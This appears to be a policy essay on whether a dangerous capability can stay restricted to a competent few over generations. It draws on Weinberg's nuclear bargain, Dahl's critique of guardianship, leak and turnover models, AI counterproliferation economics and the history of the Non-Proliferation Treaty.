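# Whether Control of Dangerous AI by a Competent Few Can Last Across Generations

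## What it means for a few experts to guard a dangerous capability

Governments and companies sometimes deal with a dangerous technology by restricting it to a small group they judge fit to hold it. Nuclear weapons are the best-known case. Medical licensing is a milder one, which allows only qualified surgeons to operate on patients. Some AI developers have recently taken the same approach, offering certain frontier models (those among the most capable at a given time) only to users they have approved. These restrictions are too new to show whether control by a competent few can last as more people become able to acquire the capability and the people guarding it retire, but the decades-long record of older technologies offers some evidence.

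A *gatekeeping regime* is an arrangement in which a small approved group holds a dangerous capability and law, secrecy, licensing or cost keeps others from it. The *keepers* are the approved group, whether states, companies, officials or licensed professionals. The *excluded population* is everyone the regime exists to keep out. The definition includes cost, although nobody enacts it, because a capability that takes a national budget to acquire stays with a few holders regardless of the law until the price falls.

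*Erosion from outside* occurs when control weakens because more of the excluded population can acquire the capability. *Erosion from within* occurs when control weakens because the keepers forget, grow careless, lower their standards or change their aims. The two need different remedies. A foreign laboratory can work out the method for itself however disciplined the keepers are, and banning all exports won't correct operators who have stopped reading the gauges.

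"Generation" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to three time scales. A human generation is about 25 to 30 years, long enough for people who remember a disaster to be replaced by people who have only heard of it. A staff generation is the few years it takes an institution's staff to turn over. A model generation is the time between successive AI models, which is now months. Guarding a capability for thirty years therefore spans one human generation, several staff generations and, at the present pace, dozens of model generations.

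### Weinberg's bargain

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who worked on reactor design in the Manhattan Project and directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 1955 to 1973, was one of the first to ask what it would take to guard a dangerous technology for a very long time. In a 1971 lecture, printed in *Science* in 1972, he said that nuclear engineers had made "a Faustian bargain with society" (the passage is reproduced on the blog Nuclear Green, 2010). They offered an almost inexhaustible source of energy in the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it burns. In return they asked for "both a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" to which people were not accustomed. Weinberg still held this view a quarter of a century later, and repeated the passage in a sequel that appeared in Japanese as *社会制度と原子力(その2)* (1996), or "Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy, Part 2".

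The demand followed from the physics of reactors. A large reactor contains about 15 billion curies of radioactivity, which cannot be turned off and only decays with time, and it will melt if its operators stop cooling it too soon after shutdown. Weinberg also noticed that nearly all the harms of nuclear power appear only when something fails. A well-run reactor is fairly harmless, so the safety of nuclear power depends on the people running it. A standard of care good enough for a hundred reactors might not be enough for ten thousand.

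Weinberg's *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future* (1977) proposed five measures to meet the general demand. He wanted to confine the industry to a few sites with few neighbours. A thousand American reactors could fit on a hundred sites of 40 square miles each, with another 1,000 square miles for waste. Security there would return to roughly wartime levels. Weinberg admitted that this sacrificed freedom for order, but argued that the loss would be limited to 5,000 square miles and perhaps 200,000 people. Those people would form a professional cadre, since a plant superintendent had at least as much responsibility as the pilot of a Boeing 747. Specialised generating consortia would replace ordinary utilities, which had treated the reactor as a new kind of boiler. Finally, some long-lived body, probably backed by government, had to remain answerable for each plant as long as the plant held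 appreciable radioactivity, even if an accident bankrupted the owner.

These measures reinforce one another. A big isolated site is easier to guard, and it also employs enough specialists to train their own successors. Writing in *Nuclear Energy* in 1979, Weinberg drew on experience at Oak Ridge to argue that large sites develop an organisational memory that survives staff turnover, so a small mishap on one unit is unlikely to recur on its neighbour five years later.

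He had much less to offer against erosion from outside. Large sites would suit resident international inspectors, and a country that meant to divert fuel to weapons would first have to expel them, which would reveal its intent. But he thought the best anyone could hope for was to delay the spread of nuclear weapons. By 1979 he was writing that nobody could prevent Pakistan or South Africa from making bombs if they were determined to.

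Longevity was the hardest requirement. Weinberg (1978), in *Beyond the Technological Fix*, asked for "a sort of immortality" and pointed to the Dutch dikes, which a dedicated cadre had maintained for about a thousand years. He conceded that nobody can guarantee such permanence, and recalled that Hitler's thousand-year Reich crumbled in about a decade. Europe's cathedrals and universities encouraged him more. Each had a fixed and almost hallowed site, so he proposed dedicating nuclear sites in perpetuity, as countries dedicate national parks. Decommissioning a reactor would then mean little more than locking the door, because each generation would teach the next to leave it alone. This argument is close to circular because it assumes that each generation will teach the next, which is what a sceptic doubts. Dedicating the land permanently does not resolve that doubt.

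Allen Kneese, who ran the environmental programme at the research institute Resources for the Future, had already attacked the comparison with the dikes in 1973. In *The Faustian Bargain*, he argued that the problem was irreversibility, because radioactive waste would need isolation for perhaps 200,000 years and no known government has lasted more than a tiny fraction of that time. He also noted that the North Sea had broken through the Dutch dikes in the 1950s. Kneese believed that nobody died, but the 1953 flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, which strengthens his argument. He added that continued success can reduce vigilance, and cited the three American astronauts who burned to death in a simple accident, in a programme that was supposedly taking every precaution.

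Another reply to Weinberg is that better engineering could reduce the need for guards. Nuclear Green argues that the molten-salt reactor, which Weinberg's own laboratory developed, had already offered a way out of the bargain. Weinberg championed that reactor, but he did not think any design would remove the need for lasting institutions, because a large reactor 500 years in the future would hold as much radioactivity as one in his day.

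Weinberg's career exposed a gap in the scheme. None of the five measures protects a member who complains, so a cadre can keep its numbers and salaries and still lose that person. *Alvin M. Weinberg* (Roberto and Nestor, 2014) reports that his worries about reactor safety brought him into growing conflict with the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American nuclear research, and with the chairman of the congressional committee on atomic energy. Late in 1972, the year his lecture appeared in *Science*, he learned that he would lose the directorship. Roberto and Nestor do not say outright that he lost it because of the conflict.

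### Dahl's objection

The New York Sun's *Alvin Weinberg, 91, Directed Oak Ridge Lab* lists "nuclear priesthood" among Weinberg's catch phrases. The public does not elect a priesthood, and Kneese had already argued that physicists and economists cannot legitimately decide to impose nuclear hazards on distant generations, and that Congress should decide after a full national debate.

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, made the fuller case and applied it to nuclear weapons. In a 1953 essay, excerpted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016), he wrote that institutionalised secrecy had given a few people control over decisions of enormous consequence. His book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* followed in 1985. Dahl uses "guardianship" to mean rule by a minority with superior knowledge and virtue, where virtue is the ability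 and the will to pursue the public good. Plato gave the idea its classic form, and Dahl also found it in Confucius and in Lenin's doctrine of the vanguard party.

Dahl (1985), in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture condensed from the book, begins with the strongest case for rule by expert guardians. Hardly any policy is as complex as nuclear weapons policy, and none has larger consequences, so if experts deserve to rule anywhere, they deserve to rule here. Dahl then goes through the choices this policy involves, such as whether it is permissible to risk a nuclear war in order to deter one, which targets are permissible, and whether surrender might ever be better than fighting on. Technical knowledge helps with each question but settles none of them. In a German war game of 1962, the planners chose only military targets, and the simulated deaths still came to between 10 and 15 million. An expert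 can supply that figure, but an expert's training does not cover whether any purpose justifies that many deaths.

Whether a risk is acceptable depends on the value of each outcome, its probability, and whether one would rather pursue the best result or avoid the worst. Only the probabilities are plainly a matter for experts, and almost nobody can specify them for nuclear war. Dahl concluded that there is no reason to credit the few people who make nuclear decisions with special moral competence, and that their specialisation may even dull their moral sense. Schaefer (1986), reviewing *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, interprets Dahl as allowing citizens to leave decisions to better-informed bodies without granting those bodies better moral judgement. On this reading, the remedy for public ignorance is information that everyone can reach and understand.

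Dahl himself stated part of the guardians' reply. They claim only adequate knowledge and virtue, within human limits, and say a state can train people who fall short. They concede that brutal regimes have abused the idea of guardianship, but argue that democracy would also look bad if judged by its worst examples.

A better reply is that holding a capability is different from ruling with it. A legislature can decide who may hold the capability, for what purposes and under whose inspection, and leave the keepers only to handle it. Similarly, an airline pilot has sole control of the aircraft but does not choose the route. Dahl's remedy also has a problem when the capability is dangerous, because some of the information that would help the public judge a weapon would also help someone build one.

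This reply seems right, but it depends on outsiders being able to check the experts. In the United States, as Arms Control Wonk points out, one person decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and Congress has no part in the decision. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* adds that most of the people a nuclear war would affect live outside the deciding state and have no say.

Dahl was writing about legitimacy, but his objection also applies to durability. Experts who set their own goals can change them, and secrecy makes the change hard to notice. Public consent also affects whether an arrangement survives. When Weinberg wrote his outline, American voters had rejected nuclear moratorium bills by two to one, but he took little comfort from this because he thought an energy source that a third of the public feared or rejected would not last.

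### Three hypotheses and how to test them

Three rival hypotheses about how gatekeeping regimes age are worth testing empirically. One is that they decay through the mechanism in Kneese's remark about success and vigilance: years without incident persuade the keepers that the precautions are excessive, and newcomers never learn why anyone took them. If this hypothesis is right, standards should slip with each change of staff while the number of holders grows, and little should reverse the trend.

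A second hypothesis is that regimes strengthen after shocks. Weinberg took this view of Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a reactor core partly melted in March 1979. He wrote that summer that the accident could be "the salvation of nuclear energy", since it would bring tougher regulation and had taught every utility that its existence might depend on avoiding another. He had a precedent in aviation. Around 1960 a Swedish engineer had warned that, if the accident rate stayed constant, the growth of air travel would lead to several serious accidents a day by about 2000, but flying had since become much safer. If this hypothesis is right, the record should show slack periods that repeatedly end in an accident and tighter rules.

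The mechanism needs accidents that the regime can survive. Three Mile Island released 10 to 15 curies of radioactive iodine, a tiny fraction of what such a reactor holds, and by Weinberg's account it injured no one among the public. If the first serious failure is a catastrophe, any lesson from it comes too late to prevent the harm.

The third hypothesis is that regimes survive while their purpose changes. Oak Ridge is an example. It began as a pilot plant for making plutonium, and the physicist Freeman Dyson, whom Roberto and Nestor quote, called the laboratory that Weinberg took over "little more than a bomb factory". Weinberg worried constantly about its survival, and therefore about its purpose, and he found it work in desalination, civil defence and environmental research. That change was benign, but it shows that an institution can last as long as Weinberg wanted by moving on to other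 work. Anyone who checks only whether the organisation still exists will mistake its survival for successful guarding.

A regime can also tighten after an accident and then decay for thirty years, so a short period of observation may support the wrong hypothesis. Five measures help distinguish the hypotheses. The number of holders and the time until outsiders catch up mostly track erosion from outside, while the other three mostly track erosion from within.

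| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of holders | States, firms or people that have the capability | The keepers may have admitted new holders on purpose |
| Time until the excluded catch up | The interval between the first keeper and the first outsider to acquire it | Some outsiders could catch up and choose not to |
| Strictness of rules | What the rules require, and how often anyone enforces them | Rules may loosen because the danger proved smaller than people feared |
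| Accident rate | Accidents and near misses per year of operation | Rare accidents leave long clean records |
| Competence of keepers | Test results, experience, pay, unfilled posts | Certificates can outlast skill |

Even a long record without accidents may not rule out a dangerous accident rate. Before Three Mile Island, Western light-water reactors and the American nuclear navy had together run for about 1,500 reactor-years without a meltdown, and Weinberg was comfortable with that record. The best-known official study put the chance of a meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and perhaps as high as 1 in 2,000. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of no meltdown in 1,500 reactor-years is about e^(−1500*r*), which falls below 5 per cent only when *r* exceeds roughly 1 in 500. The record was therefore compatible with a meltdown rate four times the study's upper figure.

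Competence is even harder to observe, so it has to be inferred from indirect signs. Weinberg looked at pay. In 1979 a pilot on transatlantic 747s earned about $100,000, perhaps half the airline president's salary, while a nuclear plant superintendent earned $40,000, about a fifth of the utility president's. He took this as evidence that utilities still thought of a reactor as just another generating station.

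The choice of cases can distort the answer as much as the choice of measure, because people remember and write about famous failures disproportionately. Fame does not follow harm closely either. Weinberg complained that Three Mile Island was the biggest story of its year, whereas the collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife in 1977, which killed hundreds of people, left the front pages within days. Years in which nothing leaks go unreported. Secrecy can make the record look better than it was, because it hides near misses and leaves the keepers to write much of the history. A fair test has to pick regimes by the kind of capability they guard, before looking at how they turned out, and count the uneventful years along with the disasters.

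## How numbers, falling costs and staff turnover weaken a restriction

A restriction on a dangerous capability can weaken even if every keeper means well. The number of keepers may grow, the capability may become cheap enough for outsiders to afford, or the people who understood the precautions may retire. Simple mathematics shows how fast these changes can happen and which assumptions the answers depend on.

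### More holders mean more failures

Suppose that *N* holders each have a small chance *p* of causing a serious failure in any given year. Suppose also that the failures are independent, so that one holder's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. Over *t* years the expected number of failures is *pNt*, and the chance of at least one is

1 − exp(−*pNt*),

where exp(−*x*) means e^(−*x*). When *pNt* is small, this is almost the same as *pNt* itself, so doubling the number of holders is as bad as doubling the failure rate of each one.

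Weinberg applied this reasoning to his own industry. He took the official estimate of 0.00005 meltdowns per reactor per year and assumed that breeders would be as safe as existing reactors. A chance of 1 in 20,000 a year looks acceptable to a utility with one reactor, but a thousand American breeders would have a meltdown every 20 years on average. Some scenarios had 10,000 large breeders worldwide, which would mean one meltdown every two years on average. At that rate, by the formula, the chance of a decade without a meltdown is under 1 per cent.

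Only about a quarter of those meltdowns would badly breach the containment building, but Weinberg doubted that the industry would survive them. Regulators ground every DC-10 if too many malfunction anywhere in the world, and he expected the public to treat breeders the same way, so each keeper's future depends on how the others behave.

The total stays constant only if *p* falls as fast as *N* rises. If the number of holders grows by 10 per cent a year, each holder's failure rate has to fall by about 9 per cent a year. This is possible. American law set a target for breeders of one meltdown per million reactor-years. At that rate, 10,000 reactors would have had one meltdown a century. Weinberg expected gradual improvements in the technology to help.

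Real holders also differ in how likely they are to fail, so the sum of their individual failure rates replaces *pN*. A few bad holders can account for most of that sum. If 99 holders each have a 0.1 per cent chance of failure a year and one has a 30 per cent chance, that one adds about three times as much to the expected number of failures as the other 99 combined. A regime that doubles its membership but keeps out the worst applicants may be safer than a small one that admits a single reckless member.

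The independence assumption is wrong when holders share a design flaw or a bad manual. For the same average *p*, failures come in clusters separated by long quiet periods. A clean record is then weaker evidence of safety, because many holders who would all fail together provide little more information than one.

### How many people can keep a secret

Some regimes rely on secrecy, and for them *N* is the number of people who know the secret. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the Oxford physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate *p* for this case. He wanted to know whether an alleged conspiracy such as a faked Moon landing could have stayed hidden. He assumed that a single leak, deliberate or accidental, is enough to expose everything. His formula for the chance of exposure is 1 − exp(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*]). For small *pN* the bracket is almost equal to *pN*, which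 gives the formula above. The two formulas differ for huge groups, because the bracket can never exceed one leak a year.

Grimes got his values of *p* from three real scandals. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each scandal came out, and calculated *p* from that.

| Scandal | People involved | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
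| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mass internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (PRISM) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He used the lowest figure, about 4 in a million, so that his estimate would err in the conspirators' favour. At that rate, a group can keep the chance of exposure within 5 per cent for ten years with up to 1,257 members, for fifty years with up to 251, and for a century with up to 125.

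These limits depend almost entirely on which scandal is used to estimate *p*. If *p* is 4 in a million, 1,000 people would keep a secret for 250 years on average. At the FBI rate of roughly 250 in a million, they would keep it for four years, and only about 21 people could share a secret for ten years with a 5 per cent risk of exposure.

The estimates for single scandals are not much firmer. The PRISM figure is based on the agency's whole staff, though Grimes acknowledges that far fewer people probably knew about the programme. For the FBI, he counted 500 forensic staff over six years. Counting only the 28 agents who did the discredited hair analysis raises *p* to about 0.004, while counting from the laboratory's foundation 66 years earlier lowers it to about 0.00002. Even with exact numbers of people and years, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a constant leak rate estimated from a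 single exposure would span a factor of about 150.

The estimate of *p* is also biased upward, because all three secrets came out and the sample omits those that people kept. Grimes thought that his generous counts of conspirators more than made up for this. Perhaps they do for scandals, but dangerous technologies may be different. Insiders have strong moral reasons to reveal that doctors are withholding penicillin and to keep quiet about how to build a bomb.

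Readers of the paper soon found a mathematical error. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, pointed out that Grimes had used a formula for a constant leak rate in cases where the number of conspirators changes. His graph for a group of 5,000 whose members gradually die showed the chance of exposure peaking at 38 per cent after 29 years and then falling, which is impossible because the chance that a secret has already leaked cannot fall over time.

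Grimes accepted the point and, in *Correction* (2016), replaced the product of rate and time with an integral, which adds up the leak rate over the years as the group changes. His results for groups of constant size did not change. Martin Robbins, who joined the discussion that nmrqip had started, raised the more serious objection that nobody can derive a general value of *p* from three cases when the estimate from one is more than 50 times the others. The paper's handling editor, Chris Bauch, answered that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. That defence works for Grimes's purpose, since a low *p* is the cautious choice for arguing that huge conspiracies fail, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to know how long a real secret will last.

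The corrected formula is still useful for secrets that a growing number of people must share. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applies it to an imaginary plot among about 53,000 employees of public health bodies. At the paper's lowest leak rate, the chance of exposure reaches 50 per cent after 171 weeks. If the plot must also include the growing number of scientists who publish on the virus, it reaches 50 per cent after only 50 weeks. A regime that has to share its secret with more people each year therefore fails much sooner than its original size would suggest.

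### One mistaken actor is enough

Keepers normally want to avoid meltdowns and leaks, but they may also cause harm through deliberate acts done in good faith, such as publishing a dangerous method because they believe the world will be better for it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models this problem. Several actors can each take some step alone, and each wants to take it only if it would serve the common good. None of them knows the step's true value, so each estimates it with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive.

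If the step is actually harmful and each actor has a chance *p* of misjudging it, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at 1 per cent, this chance is about 5 per cent for five actors and 63 per cent for a hundred. In the paper's own example, the harm is about as large as a typical error of judgement. Each actor then has a 16 per cent chance of misjudging the step, and with four actors the chance that at least one takes it is about 50 per cent.

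Selecting keepers for good character does not solve this, because everyone in the model already has good character. Better judgement would help, and so would having fewer actors. People outside the group also count as actors once they can take the step. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb, whose mechanism only four governments are thought to have known until the late 1970s. All four kept it secret, but the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it.

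The formula again assumes independent errors. If a hundred actors all rely on the same expert report, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and if they always make the same errors, the chance that any of them acts wrongly is only 1 per cent. Most real groups are somewhere between fully independent and fully alike, so 63 per cent is an upper limit for a hundred actors who each have a 1 per cent error rate.

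Actors who know about the curse can compensate by demanding stronger evidence before they act, or by letting one party decide for everyone. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas show in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action, though they would rather people deferred to laws and existing institutions. This is an argument for gatekeeping by a central authority and against loose groups whose members each use their own discretion.

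The same mathematics makes it hard for a regime that needs unanimity to tighten its rules. If a hundred members must all agree to a good change, and each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them blocks it. A regime can therefore be both too easy to break and too hard to repair, depending on which decisions it leaves to individual members.

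Whether the unilateralist's curse does harm depends on what people do when they act alone. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record does not support their advice to conform. This is consistent with their model, because when a step is beneficial, having many independent actors makes it more likely that someone will take it despite the others' doubts. The case for restricting the number of actors therefore depends on showing that the harm from misusing the capability would outweigh such benefits.

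### When the capability gets cheaper

The number of holders usually depends on the price. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research institute RAND, models this for AI. Each actor compares what a capability is worth to it with the cost of acquiring it, and at first only a few value it enough to pay. Better hardware, more efficient algorithms and the spread of knowledge then lower the cost, so more actors find the capability worth acquiring. The regime will tolerate only a certain amount of access and has to stop everyone else who seeks it. That burden grows as the cost falls, even if policy stays the same, and may eventually exceed what the regime can sustain.

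In Sytsma's model, a restriction fails only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. Governments can raise the cost of acquiring dangerous AI, for example through export controls or rules on access to cloud computing. They can also invest in enforcement methods whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors to monitor rises.

This example uses invented numbers to compare these measures. Suppose a capability costs $1 billion today and the cost falls by two-thirds each year. Ten actors would pay $1 billion for it, and the number of willing buyers grows tenfold each time the cost falls by 90%. The regime tolerates 20 holders and can monitor and stop 500 others.

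| Year | Cost | Actors willing to pay | Actors to stop | Actors to stop if a barrier multiplies the cost by ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $1 billion | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | $333 million | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | $111 million | 90 | 70 | 0 |
| 3 | $37 million | 270 | 250 | 7 |
| 4 | $12 million | 810 | 790 | 61 |
| 5 | $4 million | 2,430 | 2,410 | 223 |

The number of actors to stop passes 500 after about 3.6 years without the barrier and 5.7 years with it. The difference is the time the cost takes to fall tenfold, which is log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1 years. A barrier that multiplied the cost by a hundred would delay this point by only 4.2 years, because each tenfold increase adds the same fixed period. Making enforcement ten times cheaper, so that the regime could stop 5,000 actors on the same budget, would also add about two years in this example.

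The relevant cost is that of reaching a fixed level of capability. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, notes that the cost of training the very best model keeps rising, which can make AI seem harder to acquire even as last year's capabilities get cheaper. She concludes that preventing the spread of misusable models indefinitely is the wrong goal, especially over more than a couple of years. The cost can also fall suddenly. When a developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the cost of its capabilities drops almost to zero for everyone at once. The measured lag between closed and open-weight models may therefore be a better guide than training costs.

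Sytsma recommends using the time that barriers buy to control whatever else an actor needs to turn an AI capability into harm, since those inputs may stay scarce after the models have spread. This could work because, in the long run, a fixed cost protects better than a much larger cost that keeps falling. In the illustration, suppose that doing harm also requires laboratory equipment that always costs $20 million. However cheap the AI becomes, no more than 500 actors will pay the full price. The regime tolerates 20 of them and can stop the other 480, so it never runs out of capacity.

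Defenders also have to use a head start well. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, models a bank that gets access to a powerful AI system before an attacker does. The bank repairs the weaknesses it finds, while the attacker needs to find only one. The head start helps the bank, and making the bank liable for breaches gives it a reason to use that time. But an attacker who expects those repairs will hurry, so the extra spending on defence can exceed the harm it prevents. In the paper's main case, full liability is the best policy if the head start is long enough, although delaying everyone else's access has costs that may justify a shorter one.

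### When the staff changes

A restriction can erode from within so gradually that nobody notices. Suppose 15 per cent of an institution's staff leave each year and recruits replace them. (This rate and those that follow are illustrative.) If everyone is equally likely to leave, the share of the original staff who remain after *t* years is 0.85^*t*, which is 44 per cent after five years, 20 per cent after ten and less than 1 per cent after thirty. Recent recruits often leave sooner than veterans, so a core of long-serving staff may last longer, but nearly all of the original staff will leave within a human generation.

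Staff turnover reduces what an organisation knows only if recruits learn less than their colleagues know. Suppose each recruit learns 80 per cent of what the average colleague knows. If 15 per cent of the staff are replaced each year, average knowledge falls by 3 per cent a year, because the replacements know a fifth less. After ten years 74 per cent remains, and after thirty years 40 per cent. The loss compounds because each year's recruits learn from colleagues who know less, on average, than those who taught the year before.

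An institution can limit the knowledge it loses to staff turnover in two ways, with different results. It can write down part of what it knows as a procedure that every recruit learns in full, or it can run regular training that restores a tenth of the missing knowledge each year.

| Arrangement | Knowledge left after 10 years | After 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruits learn 80 per cent from colleagues | 74% | 40% |
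| As above, but a written procedure preserves 60 per cent of the original knowledge | 89% | 76% |
| No written procedure, but annual training restores a tenth of what is missing | 84% | 79% |

The written procedure does better at first, but the unwritten part continues to decay until only the 60 per cent on paper is left. The unwritten part is tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire through practice, and it may include the reasons for the rules. Staff who know a rule but not its purpose are more likely to drop it when it becomes inconvenient. With annual training, the level settles at about 79 per cent and stays there as long as the training continues.

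Training can restore lost knowledge only if the trainers have a source other than their colleagues' memories, such as tests on the real equipment, realistic drills or studies of actual accidents. Otherwise, the annual course teaches the same reduced version again. Large sites of the kind Weinberg favoured improve the 80 per cent figure, because recruits work beside more experienced people, but they don't provide this outside check.

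Turnover also weakens regimes that depend on secrecy, even if the institution loses no competence, because people who leave still know the secret. With 1,000 posts and 15 per cent turnover, another 150 people learn it every year. At 4 leaks per million people per year, a fixed group of 1,000 would have an 11 per cent chance of a leak in thirty years. With this turnover, the chance rises to 32 per cent if former staff remain as likely to talk as current ones.

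### What the cases should show if the models are right

The price of a capability should predict which restrictions fail because outsiders acquire it. If the price falls quickly and the capability requires no scarce input, outsiders should acquire it within years, however disciplined the current holders are. The number of holders should grow slowly if an essential input stays expensive. If a cheap and widely wanted capability stayed with a few holders for decades, that would be evidence against this prediction, and might mean that most of those who could acquire it had chosen not to.

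Barriers should delay outsiders by a roughly predictable period. If a technology gets ten times cheaper every two years, controls should delay outsiders by about two years for each tenfold increase in the cost they face, whether the government imposes the controls early or late. A much longer delay would suggest that the controls had restricted a chokepoint, a scarce input that outsiders could neither make nor replace.

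Accident records can be used to test the hypotheses about ageing. If *p* is constant, a long period without accidents does not change the chance of one next year. If regimes decay through complacency, that chance should rise with the time since the last accident. If the people running them learn from accidents, it should fall sharply after each one. Where the number of holders has grown many times over without more accidents, as in aviation, *p* must have fallen, and it matters whether this was because the machines improved or because the people in charge of them did.

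If the turnover model is right, skills should disappear as fast as staff are replaced, starting with those that nobody practises or writes down. Evidence of how quickly people forget a disaster can test this, as can examinations that keepers must retake throughout their careers. The model leaves out changes of aim, so it could not explain a regime whose skilled and experienced keepers started using the capability for something else.

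In these models, falling costs also weaken a restriction much faster than staff turnover does. If costs fall threefold a year, they fall about 59,000-fold in a decade, while the institution in the turnover example loses a quarter of its knowledge. When costs fall that fast, outsiders should catch up long before the institution has forgotten much. Forgetting should matter most where the number of holders hardly changes, so nuclear weapons are a good case in which to look for it.

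## Nuclear weapons and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Five of them tested a bomb within twenty years of its invention. If states had kept acquiring nuclear weapons at that rate, about twenty would have them now, but no state has acquired them since North Korea's first test in 2006. Nuclear weapons have stayed restricted to a few states for about three human generations, which is the strongest evidence against the view that all such restrictions decay.

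### Forecasts and results

American analysts at first underestimated how fast the bomb would spread. A 1949 intelligence report estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first weapon in mid-1953, and in 1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one a few months after the report. Carl Robichaud, who runs grant-making on nuclear risk, tells this history in the magazine Asterisk and writes that forecasters then overestimated the spread. The scholar Moeed Yusuf surveyed studies written between 1949 and 1964 and found that an overwhelming majority treated further spread as inevitable. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that every country able to make the bomb had so far made it.

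President Kennedy's famous warning of March 1963 drew on a secret study that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a month earlier.

| Forecast | What it predicted | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| McNamara, February 1963 | Eight states might acquire weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel | China and Israel did. India tested a device in 1974 and South Africa built bombs later. The other four never did |
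| Kennedy, March 1963 | 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s | Seven had built or tested a device by the end of 1974 |
| CIA, 1975 | Ten more states had the potential and the incentive | Three more built weapons: South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea |

McNamara's list was a fair guide to who could build a bomb, and half the states on it eventually did. His study also predicted that many more would follow as the cost fell by a factor of two to five. It wrongly assumed, as Healey had, that countries would build a bomb once they could. The CIA's forecasts were also unstable. Before India's test, the agency expected only one new nuclear state between 1966 and 1976, but a year after the test it listed ten candidates.

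A failed forecast does not prove that the restriction worked. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and a warning can turn out false because governments act on it. Demand may also have been weaker than analysts believed. *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear states. Robichaud gives more of the credit to governments that weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against the bomb. Some demand certainly existed, since a dozen countries, including Sweden, Canada and Australia, seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons from the 1950s on. About two dozen countries still keep some of the means to build a bomb as a hedge, so many of the excluded countries could catch up but have chosen not to.

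### What the treaty permits and requires

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Lawful possession under the treaty therefore depends on when a state first tested a device, not on its competence. China qualified with its first test, in October 1964, and was in the middle of the Cultural Revolution when the treaty opened for signature.

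The five promise not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone else, and all other members promise not to acquire them. In return, the others may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, with technical help, and the five undertake, without a deadline, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Each member also gains some assurance that its neighbours will not acquire nuclear weapons, which probably matters more to many states than the technical help.

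Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, check that members without nuclear weapons are keeping their promise. Under the basic agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and the inspectors verify that none of the material is missing. They should normally check highly enriched uranium every month, because a state could quickly turn it into a bomb. The treaty does not forbid members to enrich uranium or to separate plutonium from used fuel, the two ways to make bomb material. A member can therefore lawfully come very close to having a weapon, and it may leave the treaty on three months' notice.

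The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty accept IAEA inspection only at civilian sites that they volunteer. Their arsenals are not inspected, so each state decides for itself how carefully to handle its weapons.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". France and China did not join until 1992. Several states with active weapons programmes or ambitions also stayed out at first. Among them, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa have since joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never have. The treaty now has 190 members, or 191 counting North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. It was originally set to last only 25 years, but its members made it permanent in 1995.

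### How the rules tightened

India's test in May 1974 used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded with a "trigger list" of nuclear items that they would sell only if the buyer accepted IAEA safeguards on them. The main exporters also began meeting as the London Club, later the Nuclear Suppliers Group, to agree on voluntary guidelines for sensitive sales. Participating countries then wrote these guidelines into their own laws.

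Iraq exposed a different weakness. It belonged to the treaty and had inspectors at its declared sites, but it ran a hidden weapons programme elsewhere, which was discovered after the Gulf War of 1991. In the same decade the IAEA learned that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. The agency responded to these cases in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and quicker access, including to places a state has not declared as nuclear. The protocol binds only states that accept it, and about 140 had done so by 2023.

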